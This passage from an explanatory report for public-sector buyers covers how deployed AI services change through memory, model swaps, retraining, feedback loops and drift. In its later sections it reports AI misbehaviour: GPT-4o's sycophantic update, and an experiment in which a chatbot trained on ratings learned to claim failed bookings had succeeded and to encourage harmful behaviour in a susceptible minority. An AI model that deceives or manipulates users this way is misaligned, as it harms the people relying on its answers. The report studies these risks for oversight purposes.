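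The three researchers work for the company that makes the memory product, and the test conditions were favourable because the agent repeated the same tasks and always received correct feedback. A council with varied cases and hurried officers should expect a smaller effect. Still, the effect is large enough that buyers can't assume "frozen" means "unchanging".

Tablan and colleagues also had two models read each other's accumulated notes. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it used notes from Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model. Lessons can therefore carry over when a new model replaces the one that wrote them, and mistaken lessons presumably can too.

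In that experiment, automated filters screened the notes without human review. PromptQL's *Baking it all in*, a vendor's presentation of a data analysis product, describes a system in which users propose corrections and an administrator approves each one, declines it or asks for clarification. A buyer could reasonably ask for that administrator role. It could also ask for a log of the exact passages and notes used in each answer, because the question and the model's name aren't enough to reconstruct the answer. Once someone finds a harmful note, they can delete it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts this with harmful patterns in a model's parameters, which nobody knows how to remove reliably.

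### A new model underneath

The biggest change may come when the supplier, or the supplier's own supplier, replaces the model with another one. They can do this without any data from the buyer.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 AI agents for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) and found that 17 of the agents ran on closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A supplier with its own named model may also have built it from another company's. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* discloses that the model of that name, like its predecessor, was built from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. An open model gives the supplier more control, because the supplier can keep its own copy for as long as it likes.

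New releases, lower prices and the retirement of old versions can all prompt a supplier to switch models. According to coverage collected in *Last Week in AI #345* (Last Week in AI, 2026), OpenAI launched GPT‑6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT‑6.1 Sol a week later. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that GPT‑6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. A release doesn't force a supplier to switch, but a supplier that always uses the newest version would have changed its customers' service twice in those eight weeks.

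A newer model does not always improve the service built on it. Teams told Pan and colleagues that their instructions and tests become tailored to one model's behavior, and that an upgrade can break the whole workflow. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

A switch between model versions can affect every user at once. The provider can prevent it by keeping the old version available, and the supplier can prevent it by fixing the version it calls, but the buyer has only the rights in its contract. The log should record the exact version that produced each answer, because a single product name may cover more than one. According to Last Week in AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passes cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Two questions sent to the same service on the same morning can therefore go to different models.

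### How common continual learning is in 2026

Continual learning means that a deployed system keeps improving from its own use. Cursor is still unusual in doing this by changing its model's weights several times a day. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not arrived for the most advanced models. According to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026), most generative AI services do not update the model's weights while people use it, and what looks like learning comes from the instructions and retrieved material. Suppliers can also use feedback to refine those instructions or to choose a different model.

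Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, mostly in the Americas, between April and November 2025. Fourteen used models off the shelf, with no further training. Five fine-tuned theirs on examples, three of them only for selected clients, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. At most six of the 20 could therefore have been retraining on live use, and the number may be zero, since a team can fine-tune a model once and never again. Several teams avoided training because they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

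Since then, AI services have been moving towards more learning, mostly outside the model. According to *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, an article in the industry newsletter Gradient Flow, more than 20 start-ups have some form of continual learning at the core of their business. The article predicts that memory and revised instructions will spread first, because they are cheap and reversible and a person can approve each change. It predicts that routine changes to the weights will come later, starting where volume is high and feedback is clear. Cursor fits those conditions much better than a benefits office, where an officer's finding can take weeks and there are only 200 findings a month.

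Researchers are making weight changes easier to sell as a service. *CLaaS* (2026) proposes a service that retrains a model on live sessions behind an ordinary chat interface. A customer's software could keep sending requests to the same place when the model changes. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) tests changes to the context and changes to the weights in a shared set-up, and its results favour developing the two together. A buyer who asks about only one kind of change may soon miss the other.

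All this evidence is about generative AI. It doesn't show how often suppliers retrain the scoring and forecasting models that public bodies also buy. The Dutch benefits office was retraining such a model years before anybody sold an AI agent. A buyer of a service like the imaginary council's shouldn't assume that the model is frozen just because most chatbots are.

### When both promises are true

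A supplier can change a chatbot's answers without changing the underlying model. For example, a council's chatbot might tell a resident in May that she has one month to report a change of rent, but in October tell her to ring the office, because the supplier has rewritten its instructions to make it more cautious about deadlines. The supplier could still truthfully assure the council that it does not train on the council's data and that the model is frozen.

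The first promise covers only one use of one customer's records, and the second covers only the model's parameters, and only until the next release. Neither covers the rest of the service.

| What changes | Does "we do not train on your data" prevent it? | Does "the model is frozen" prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning | Only learning from this buyer's records | Yes |
| Scheduled retraining | Only on this buyer's records | No, if each new version counts as a release |
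| Fine-tuning on ratings and corrections | Only if the supplier counts these as the buyer's data | Until the next release, unless "frozen" refers only to the base model |
| Score threshold | No | No |
| Memory, documents and instructions | No | No |
| Replacement of the underlying model | No | Only until the next release |

Official advice has concentrated on keeping buyers' data out of training. The UK government's *PPN 017* (2025), a procurement note for central departments, gives the example of a video conferencing system that transcribes meetings. It expects departments to want terms that prevent the supplier from training on the recordings unless the department has agreed in writing. Such terms are a sensible protection for the recordings, but a supplier could comply with them and still replace the transcription model.

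## What goes wrong when a system learns from its own use

Much of the live data a service records depends on what the service did earlier, such as which claims it sent to officers, which answers it gave residents and which category it proposed for a letter. If the supplier relies on these records to describe the world when it retrains the model, it can end up treating the service's own mistakes as evidence that the service was right.

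### Two districts with the same error rate

Suppose a council pays benefits in two districts, and in both of them half the claims of one type contain an error. Past records show 60 errors in the first district and 40 in the second, perhaps because the first office used to have more staff. The service sends checks wherever the records show the most errors, so all 100 new checks go to the first district. Officers find 50 errors, which raises the first district's total to 110 and its share of recorded errors from 60% to 73%. After another 100 checks, the totals are 160 and 40, and the first district's share is 80%.

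This is a self-reinforcing loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data that its later versions learn from. The officers recorded every finding correctly, so an audit of their work would find no problems. The second district's total stayed at 40 because nobody looked there, but a manager comparing 160 errors with 40 could reasonably conclude that the service had found the right place to look.

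Spreading the checks in proportion to the records distorts the records less but doesn't remove the imbalance. If officers make 60 checks in the first district and 40 in the second, they find 30 and 20 errors. The records rise to 90 and 60, so the first district's share is still 60%.

The supplier could instead compare errors per check, which would come to 50% in both districts. That works with two districts and plenty of checks in each. But a real model may sort claims by dozens of characteristics at once, and officers may never have checked a claim with some combinations of them.

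### Where the loop ends

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out mathematically where such a loop leads. The paper models software that uses crime records to tell police where to patrol. It represents the records as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two areas. Every day the software draws a ball, sends an officer to the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the software adds another ball of the same colour. The proportion of red balls is therefore both the software's estimate of the red area's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there the next day.

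If both areas have the same crime rate, the proportion eventually settles at a value that depends on luck and on the starting balls. That value is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the start is 60 and 40, as in the two districts, the distribution's average is 60%, and about 95% of draws fall between 50% and 70%. More patrols don't bring the estimate closer to the true answer of 50%.

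Ensign and colleagues prove that, in their model of predictive policing, if the crime rate is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the software ends up sending the officer only to the second. The officer is slightly more likely to find crime there, and each crime found makes the software more likely to send the officer back.

The council would find few extra errors by putting all its checks in the district where errors are most common, as a benefits manager might suggest. With an 11% error rate there, 100 checks would find 11 errors, compared with about 10.5 if the council split them between the two districts in proportion to their error rates. Residents of one district would also undergo all the checks, and the council could no longer notice if the other district's error rate rose to 15%.

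Adding information that doesn't depend on patrols reduces the error. Ensign and colleagues added crimes that residents report themselves, and used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, to set the true rates. In one comparison, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols. It ended up with all of them when the urn model learned only from crimes that officers discovered. With equal weight on discovered and reported crimes, their formula gives about 60%. For a benefits office, the equivalent would be errors that claimants report without being checked.

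### Correcting the records

As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some findings, and more of them from the area that receives more visits. If police go to one area 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they discover in the first area and 10% of those in the second.

When checks are made in proportion to the records, officers find 30 errors in the first district and 20 in the second. The software keeps 40% of the first district's findings and 60% of the second's, which is 12 from each. The records become 72 and 52, and the first district's share falls from 60% to 58%. Further rounds bring it towards 50%. This works because the number kept from each district is proportional to its error rate multiplied by both districts' shares of the checks. The product of the shares is the same for both districts, so the numbers kept can differ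 only if the error rates differ.

Ensign and colleagues also tried the correction on a version of PredPol, a commercial policing product, in 300 simulated year-long runs. The predictions varied wildly from run to run without the correction, but stayed around the right ratio with it, though with a lot of noise. The correction filters the records before they reach the software, so a supplier could adopt it without rebuilding its model. But the supplier would need to know how likely each case was to be checked.

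All of this assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and the researchers warn that the correction may fail otherwise. If benefits officers read the rules more strictly in one district, their findings will differ even when the claims are the same. The correction also can't help a district that receives no checks, because there are no findings to keep.

Random checks fill that gap. The imaginary council could reserve 20 of its 200 monthly checks for claims chosen at random from those below the cut-off. Officers would then skip the 20 flagged claims with the lowest scores, and so miss only about three errors a month. But errors are rare among claims below the cut-off, 40 in 1,800, so the random checks would find only about five a year. That is enough to show that the service misses some errors, but too few to compare districts. A supplier that serves several councils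 could pool their random checks, provided it keeps them separate from the targeted ones. The Dutch benefits office also trained on some randomly chosen claims, and its selections were still lopsided, so including a few random cases in the training data does not guarantee balanced selections.

### When good predictions spoil the next model

A loop can also make a successful model worse. Suppose the council writes to every claimant with a recent rent change and asks them to confirm the amount. Many correct it before an officer reviews the claim, so the records show hardly any errors among claims with a recent rent change. When the supplier retrains the model on these records, it gives less weight to a changed rent, the council stops sending letters, and the errors return.

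*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) estimated the size of this effect in hospitals. The study used the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate what would happen if doctors acted on a model's warnings. The simulations varied how often doctors followed the warnings and how well the treatment worked. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

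The researchers set each model to catch 90% of the patients who would come to harm, and then measured its specificity, which is the share of the other patients whom it correctly leaves alone. They simulated three situations:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once on the resulting records | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
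| A hospital uses a kidney model, then builds a new model to predict death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

If a model had correctly raised no alarm for 800 out of 1,000 unharmed patients, losing 10% of its specificity would mean 80 more false alarms. The second situation matters to a public body that changes supplier, because the new supplier may train its model on records that the old service has already altered. The third might arise in a council that runs one service for benefit errors and another for rent arrears.

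These results come from simulations of one kind of model on one kind of record. Vaid and colleagues point out that hospitals rarely know in advance how often doctors will follow a model or how much the treatment will help. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid says the findings apply equally outside health care. The mechanism seems general, but nobody should apply the percentages to a benefits office.

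Public services already face this problem. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of a Scottish tool that estimates a patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission. Family doctors could already see the third version's scores and might act on them, which could affect the data used to develop the fourth. People developed each version over a long period, and none was released automatically.

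Predictions can also make themselves come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has a machine for oxygenating blood outside the body, but doesn't offer it to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. A later version of the model, trained on those deaths, gives such patients a 0% chance. The machines may have improved enough in the meantime to save some of them, but the hospital won't find out because it no longer offers them the treatment.

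A model can cause that kind of harm without being retrained. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* explains that a single version can harm people while its measured accuracy stays high. If a council refuses help to families that an unchanged model predicts will fall behind on rent anyway, more of them will fall behind, and the model will look accurate.

The minimum safeguard is a record of every case that the service influenced. Vaid and colleagues found no method of updating that worked in every situation, and concluded that hospitals may have to record when staff have used a model. With such a record, a supplier can treat "no error after a letter" differently from "no error without a letter". A stronger safeguard is to compare people affected by the service with similar people who were not. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*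 discusses withholding a model's output for randomly chosen patients, and warns that those patients may miss out on care that has become standard. Random benefit checks instead impose a delay on people whom the service had no reason to suspect. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest trials in which some hospitals or units use the model and others do not, but these are expensive and can take years.

### The European rule on feedback loops

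Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after sale or first use. Their developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with appropriate measures. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that Article 15 binds only high-risk systems, so a supplier of low-risk services has no such duty.

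The Act's wording clearly covers online learning. It may not cover a model that a supplier retrains every quarter and releases by hand, since one could argue that such a model doesn't continue to learn between releases. Yet Vaid and colleagues saw large losses after a single retraining. A supplier could therefore truthfully tell a buyer who relies on the Act that a system "does not continue to learn", even if the service has a strong self-reinforcing loop.

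The duty also starts later than the original Act provided. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, moved the start of the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Training on approval

A council chatbot that collects ratings can have a different problem from a system that chooses whom to investigate. Suppose a resident reports a change of rent two months late and asks whether it matters. The correct answer is that she may have to repay some benefit. Of every 100 people who receive that answer, 55 press thumbs-up and 45 press thumbs-down. If the chatbot tells them not to worry, 80 press thumbs-up and 20 press thumbs-down. If a thumbs-up counts as plus one and a thumbs-down as minus one, the correct answer scores an average of 0.1 and the false reassurance scores 0.6. Training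 the model to maximise the average score therefore makes it more likely to give false reassurance. Residents discover the mistake when the demand for repayment arrives weeks later, after their ratings have entered the training data.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o shows how this can happen in a carefully run company. The update combined several changes, including training on users' ratings, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. In this case, the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also said that 500 million people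 were using ChatGPT each week.

People approved this release even though some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The standard tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The company had also given the update to a small number of users, who liked it, and it chose their approval over the testers' doubts. This was circular, because the company relied partly on the same kind of ratings to train the model and to decide to release it.

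The rollout started on a Thursday and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's written instructions to limit the damage. Restoring the earlier version then took about 24 hours. Organisations that had built ChatGPT into their work had little warning, because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance.

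### Singling out the people who are easiest to please

A model can win approval without flattering every user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot model, Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They let the model talk to these users, retrained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the cycle with the new version. The four settings were therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice about risky behaviour, and politics.

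The model started out well behaved and became harmful within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the software always failed, but the simulated users couldn't see that. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A public body could have the same problem wherever residents can't see whether a chatbot has done what it says, such as passing on a repair request.

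In another experiment, only 2% of the users in therapy-like chats rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from what they said about themselves and encouraged them in harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard public tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. A buyer's own trial could miss the problem too. If 2% of residents belonged to this group and a council read 50 randomly chosen conversations, there would be a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that the sample included none of them.

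Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first, mixing standard safety examples into the training data, helped little, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. The resulting models scored higher on public tests but did not behave much better. The second, using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, worked better in some situations. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

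The experiments used no real people, and the researchers concede that one of the situations was unrealistic. The main model was small even by 2024 standards, although larger models from another family, Gemma‑2, also became more harmful. The results therefore don't predict how often a commercial chatbot will do this, but they do show that average scores can hide harm to a small group. According to Williams and colleagues, the most promising check is to inspect outputs from the conversations on which the model trained. Only whoever trained the model can do that, so a buyer has to ask the supplier to do it.

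Ratings are still useful for finding errors. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a person can look into it and write the correct answer. The supplier can then train on the verified answer instead of the rating.

### When acceptance becomes a label

Case review may not solve the problem, even though a trained officer knows more than a resident with a thumbs-up button. Software often treats an output as correct unless the reviewer changes it, so every output a reviewer lets through, right or wrong, can become a training label.

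Suppose a service sorts a council's letters. It handles 1,000 a month and files 100 of them wrongly, all in the same way: it sends requests for a payment plan to the complaints team. A clerk reviews each proposed category, changes 30 of the wrong ones and accepts the other 70 without noticing. The figures are invented, but the consequences follow from them:

- The supplier receives 1,000 labels, of which 70 are wrong, and all 70 agree with the model's existing mistake.
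- For requests for a payment plan of this kind, 70% of the labels say "complaint". A model that learns from them will go on sending such letters to the complaints team, with more examples to support the choice than before.
- The service appears to be 97% accurate, because the clerk accepted 970 of its 1,000 proposals. Its real accuracy is 90%.

If the clerk becomes busier and corrects only 10 of the wrong categories, the apparent accuracy rises to 99%. A supplier could therefore present fewer overrides as proof of improvement, without intending to mislead, when the reviewers were just tired. *Cyberism Perception–Interaction Layer*, a 2026 paper on systems that sense and respond to people, also warns that outputs can change how people label later data and can create a misleading appearance of improvement.

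The remedy is to get some labels from people who haven't seen the output. The council could ask a second clerk to sort 100 letters a month without seeing the proposed categories. If the service's real accuracy is 90%, about ten of its proposals would differ from the second clerk's choices, and the council would see the gap between 97% and 90%. The supplier could also exclude unchanged outputs from the training data unless the reviewer had recorded a reason for accepting them. That would leave less training data, and reviewers who must give a reason can start entering one without thinking.

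Even independent labels can come mainly from cases the model selected. In the Dutch benefits office, the model had selected most of the claims that officials checked.

### Hostile and careless input

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot. Tay's website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", quoted in International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist messages and Microsoft had switched it off, according to the BBC's *Tay*. The company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability.

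Microsoft's chatbot Tay provides mixed evidence about the risks of learning from the public, though writers often cite it as a lesson. *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (The Hacker News, 2016) reports that some of the offensive messages came from users who asked Tay to repeat their words, which a chatbot can do without any retraining. Tay composed other offensive messages itself. Microsoft didn't disclose the exact flaw, so outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour came from changes to the model.

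Data poisoning is the deliberate use of false or misleading records to change what a model learns. Williams and colleagues list it among the reasons user feedback is unreliable, since some people may rate harmful answers highly to get more of them. They also point out that users could train a model, on purpose or by accident, to behave harmfully only towards people with a particular profile. Anyone else testing the model would then see nothing unusual.

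Small services are easier to influence than large ones. If a council chatbot has 5,000 conversations a month and 2% of users leave a rating, the supplier receives 100 ratings. Thirty people with a shared grievance could add 30 more by rating one answer each, which would be almost a quarter of the new total of 130. The same 30 people would make no visible difference among the users of Cursor's Tab model. A model that learns only from one council's residents may suit them better, but a handful of them can also influence it more easily.

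Careless records can do similar damage. Before a holiday, one of the imaginary council's officers might clear a backlog by closing 50 claims as "no error" without reading them. At the usual rate, 15 of them would contain errors. A quarter of that month's 200 findings would come from these unread claims, and the supplier could not tell this from the findings alone. Test entries from a staff training day, or a wrong default in a drop-down menu, could have the same effect.

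To reduce both risks, the supplier can limit how much any one account contributes, hold new feedback for a few days before training on it, and look for sudden changes in its volume or direction. It can also test each new version on a set of cases with verified answers, kept separate from live feedback. If it keeps the earlier version, it can go back to it when bad records get through.

Nolte and colleagues read the EU AI Act's robustness rules as covering problems with unintended causes, and its cybersecurity rules as covering deliberate ones. Article 15(5) requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. An officer who clears a backlog isn't trying to manipulate the data, so a supplier's security team may not regard the resulting records as its concern.

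### The case for learning from use

A buyer who forbids all retraining on live data to avoid these problems will have a frozen model, which loses accuracy as circumstances change.

Speed is one advantage of learning from use. If a chatbot gives ten residents a day the wrong deadline, and the next release is 90 days away, 900 people could receive the wrong answer. A supplier that retrained every night might stop the error after the first day's corrections. But if the deadline comes from a web page or the chatbot's written instructions, somebody can correct it in minutes without retraining the model.

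The other advantage is that the model can adapt to local conditions. A model trained on claims from the whole country may work badly in a seaside town where many people have seasonal jobs, and retraining it on the town's own records can correct that. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* argues for medical models that learn continually from new data, so that less time passes between recording something and acting on it.

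There is some evidence that retraining helps. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared three versions of a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. The researchers first trained all three on records from 2016 and 2017, then ran them on records from 2018 to 2023. The version without retraining predicted correctly for 83.0% of patients on average. Retraining every six months raised this to 85.9%, and every three months to 85.7%. Most of the decline in accuracy occurred between 2020 and 2022.

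Retraining helped, but doing it twice as often brought no further gain. The conditions were also favourable, because the predictions were simulated on past records. No hospital acted on them, so the loops that Vaid and colleagues describe could not form. A benefits service whose scores decide which claims officers check can't count on the same improvement.

A system that learns from its own use also responds poorly to sudden changes. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* gives the example of a safety alert about a drug. Until doctors change their practice, there are no new records to learn from, and the old ones support the outdated treatment. Similarly, if parliament changes the benefit rules on 1 April, a model trained on the officers' findings up to March has learned the old rules. Somebody has to rewrite a rule or supply new examples by hand.

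The case for learning from use is therefore strongest where feedback is plentiful, the right answer soon becomes clear, and the service has little influence over what is recorded. Traffic lights that learn from road sensors come fairly close to meeting these conditions, although their timings also affect the traffic they measure. Services that select claims for fraud checks fall much further short, because officers learn the truth mainly about the claims the service sends them.

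### Which harms need automatic release

Release approval gives someone the chance to stop a bad version, but most of the harms above can occur even when a person approves every release, and one can occur without any retraining.

| Harm | Frozen model | A person approves each new version | What automatic release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction brings about its own outcome | Possible | Possible | Later versions can absorb the result before anyone has questioned it |
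| Checks keep returning to the same group | Records become lopsided, but the model doesn't learn from them | Possible, as the Dutch case suggests | Little, if each new version selects the same group anyway |
| Successful warnings remove the evidence for them | No retraining, so no loss from this cause | Possible after one retraining, as in the simulation by Vaid and colleagues | Several retrainings can follow before anyone notices |
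| The model learns to please its users | Not from live ratings | Happened with GPT‑4o | Nobody has the opportunity to act on a tester's doubts |
| Accepted mistakes become labels | Not possible | Possible, especially if the approver relies on override rates | Mistakes can become established sooner |
| Hostile or careless records change the model | Not possible through retraining | Possible if tests miss the change | Bad records can affect residents within hours |

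"Frozen" in the table means the supplier has stopped training on live data. If a supplier uses the word to mean only that the model stays the same between releases, the third column applies.

In the two districts, faster releases wouldn't make the loop worse. Suppose officers carry out 600 checks in a quarter and find errors in half of them. If every check goes to the first district, the records will end the quarter at 360 for the first district and 40 for the second. The result is the same whether software updates the model every night or the supplier releases one new version after three months, because every version would send the checks to the first district.

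Only automatic release lets a bad version reach residents before anyone could have checked it. This matters most for sudden changes, such as when a burst of hostile ratings on Friday evening alters the chatbot's answers by Saturday morning. If a person had to approve the new version on Monday, they might notice that the answers had changed. But the same person could approve a faulty version of the letter-sorting service after seeing that clerks accept 97% of its proposals.

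## How updates are tested, approved and reversed

A frozen model can become less accurate when the cases it receives change. The imaginary council's model gives extra weight to a recent rent change, because claims with one used to contain more errors. Suppose landlords across the town raise their rents one April, so 300 more claims than usual show a recent change, and nearly all of these extra claims are correct. The model still adds 1.2 to the sum for each one. Many of them now score higher than claims that contain errors, so the officers find 45 errors instead of 60 in their 200 checks.

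The right answer can change too. If new rules make self-employed claimants report their income every month instead of once a year, more of their claims will contain errors, and a weight of 0.8 for self-employment will be too low. Engineers call both kinds of change "drift".

### How much accuracy an ageing model loses

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues trained four common types of model on 32 datasets about hospital waiting times, flight delays, share prices and the weather. They simulated thousands of deployments by training a model on one year of records and testing it on later ones. Although they chose datasets without abrupt changes, model quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model type and dataset.

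One neural network predicted well for a year and then failed suddenly, while a simpler model stayed accurate on the same records. Monitoring incoming cases for drift is therefore not enough, because the same drift can make one model inaccurate without affecting another. The 91% figure includes both mild and severe losses, so a council can't use it to estimate how much accuracy its own service will lose.

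More recent work shows that a model can keep ranking people well while its scores become misleading. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* describes a model that was trained on American survey data from 2016 to predict severe tooth loss and was left unchanged until 2024. The chance that it would give a person with the condition a higher score than a person without it fell only from 0.864 to 0.850. But for every 100 cases the model predicted, the survey found 101 in 2016 and only 79 in 2024.

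*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of Polish intensive care records, calls this level drift. Scores become too high or too low overall, and the supplier can correct them by re-estimating the baseline. In structural drift, the weights are out of date and the supplier has to retrain the model. Level drift wouldn't matter to the imaginary council if officers always checked the 200 highest scores, because the order of the claims stays the same. It would matter if the software sent them every claim above a fixed cut-off of 0.40. If the model's starting value of −3 should now be −3.3, a claim that should score 0.33 gets 0.40.

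Some models perform almost as well when trained on older data. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on Hong Kong patients admitted in 2018. On the same ranking measure, a model trained on 2008 data scored 0.852, compared with 0.878 for one trained on 2017 data. The best score, 0.881, came from a model trained on 2013 data rather than the newest data.

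A buyer can't know in advance which kind of model it has bought. Vela and colleagues recommend measuring the error as often as possible and alerting users automatically when it passes a threshold. A page of the NHS buyer's guide to AI, *Can you manage and maintain this product after you adopt it*, advises buyers to ask how the supplier will deal with drift outside an acceptable margin. The buyer has to decide what that margin is.

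### Models that change without notice

A supplier that rents its model from another company may find that the model has changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on the same questions. One task was to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers, half of which were prime, was a prime number. GPT‑4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT‑3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

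The researchers had asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT‑4's answers averaged 638 characters in March but about four in June, because the June version skipped the reasoning and gave only a verdict. It answered "not prime" 98.7% of the time. It would have scored over 99% on a test of only non-primes, so the test would not have revealed the fault.

The June version did better on some tasks, such as answering questions that required combining several facts. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. For a buyer, the general trend matters less than the effect on its own service. A service that relied on GPT‑4's written reasoning would have lost it in June, even if the new version improved elsewhere.

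Chen and colleagues call the timing and method of OpenAI's updates to these models opaque, but both versions were available under separate dates, so a supplier could choose between them. The April 2025 update that made GPT‑4o flatter users is a clearer case of an unannounced change.

A buyer can watch for such changes cheaply by asking its chatbot the same 100 questions every week and counting how many answers differ in substance. Because a chatbot's answers vary a little even when nothing has changed, the buyer should first ask the questions twice on the same day to see how many answers normally differ. If the count jumps in a week when the supplier has reported no release, the buyer can ask the supplier whether something changed that week.

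### The steps of a controlled update

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has published detailed advice on testing changes to AI. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is for manufacturers, but much of it suits the council's letter-sorting service equally well.

A controlled update starts with a candidate, the exact version that the supplier proposes to release. The candidate includes the instructions, documents and thresholds as well as the model, since any of these can change the outputs. If an engineer rewrites the instructions after the tests, the test results no longer apply to the service that residents will get.

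The supplier tests the candidate on a fixed set of past cases that have verified answers and were not used in training. The FDA expects manufacturers to compare each new version with both the last version and the original. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. If the supplier accepts any candidate that is no more than one percentage point worse than the last, five releases can lower the letter service's accuracy from 95% to 90% without failing a test.

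A fixed test set doesn't show how the candidate handles new kinds of case. It also becomes less useful each time the supplier uses it, because developers learn which changes improve the result. The verified answers can also contain mistakes. If a clerk accepted the wrong category for a letter in the test set, a candidate that files the letter correctly will lose a mark.

Results by group can reveal harm that the overall figure does not show. Suppose the test set contains 900 typed letters and 100 handwritten ones, and the live version files 95% of each correctly. The candidate files 873 typed letters and 80 handwritten ones correctly. Its overall accuracy is 95.3%, slightly better than before, but its accuracy on handwritten letters has fallen to 80%. This check works only for groups that somebody has recorded. The check would have missed the 2% of simulated users whom the chatbot learned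 to single out in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes these checks for an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original device. The manufacturer did not use any patient's data for both training and testing, and it confirmed before release that the new version was not unacceptably worse than the previous one for any subgroup it assessed.

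In a parallel run, the candidate processes live cases alongside the current version, but nobody acts on its outputs. Suppose both versions sort the month's 1,000 letters and disagree on 60. A clerk who reads those 60, without knowing which version proposed which category, can tell which version did better. This catches recent drift and technical faults, such as a new form that the candidate can't read. It misses letters that both versions put in the same wrong category, because the clerk doesn't read them. It also can't show how people would react to the new outputs, since a resident talking to a chatbot sees only the current version's answers.

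Parallel runs are harder for benefit claims. If the candidate version selects 30 claims that the live version would leave alone, the council must check them to find out whether they contain errors, so the run affects those claimants.

At release approval, a named person or body compares the results with pass marks set before the tests. If a candidate fails, the FDA says the manufacturer should record the failure. The manufacturer should not release the change unless it finds that the cause lay outside the planned change and the candidate passes a new test. An approver can also act on doubts that no test measures. OpenAI's managers knew of such doubts before the GPT‑4o update and released it anyway, so the approver needs the authority to refuse a release even when the test results are good.

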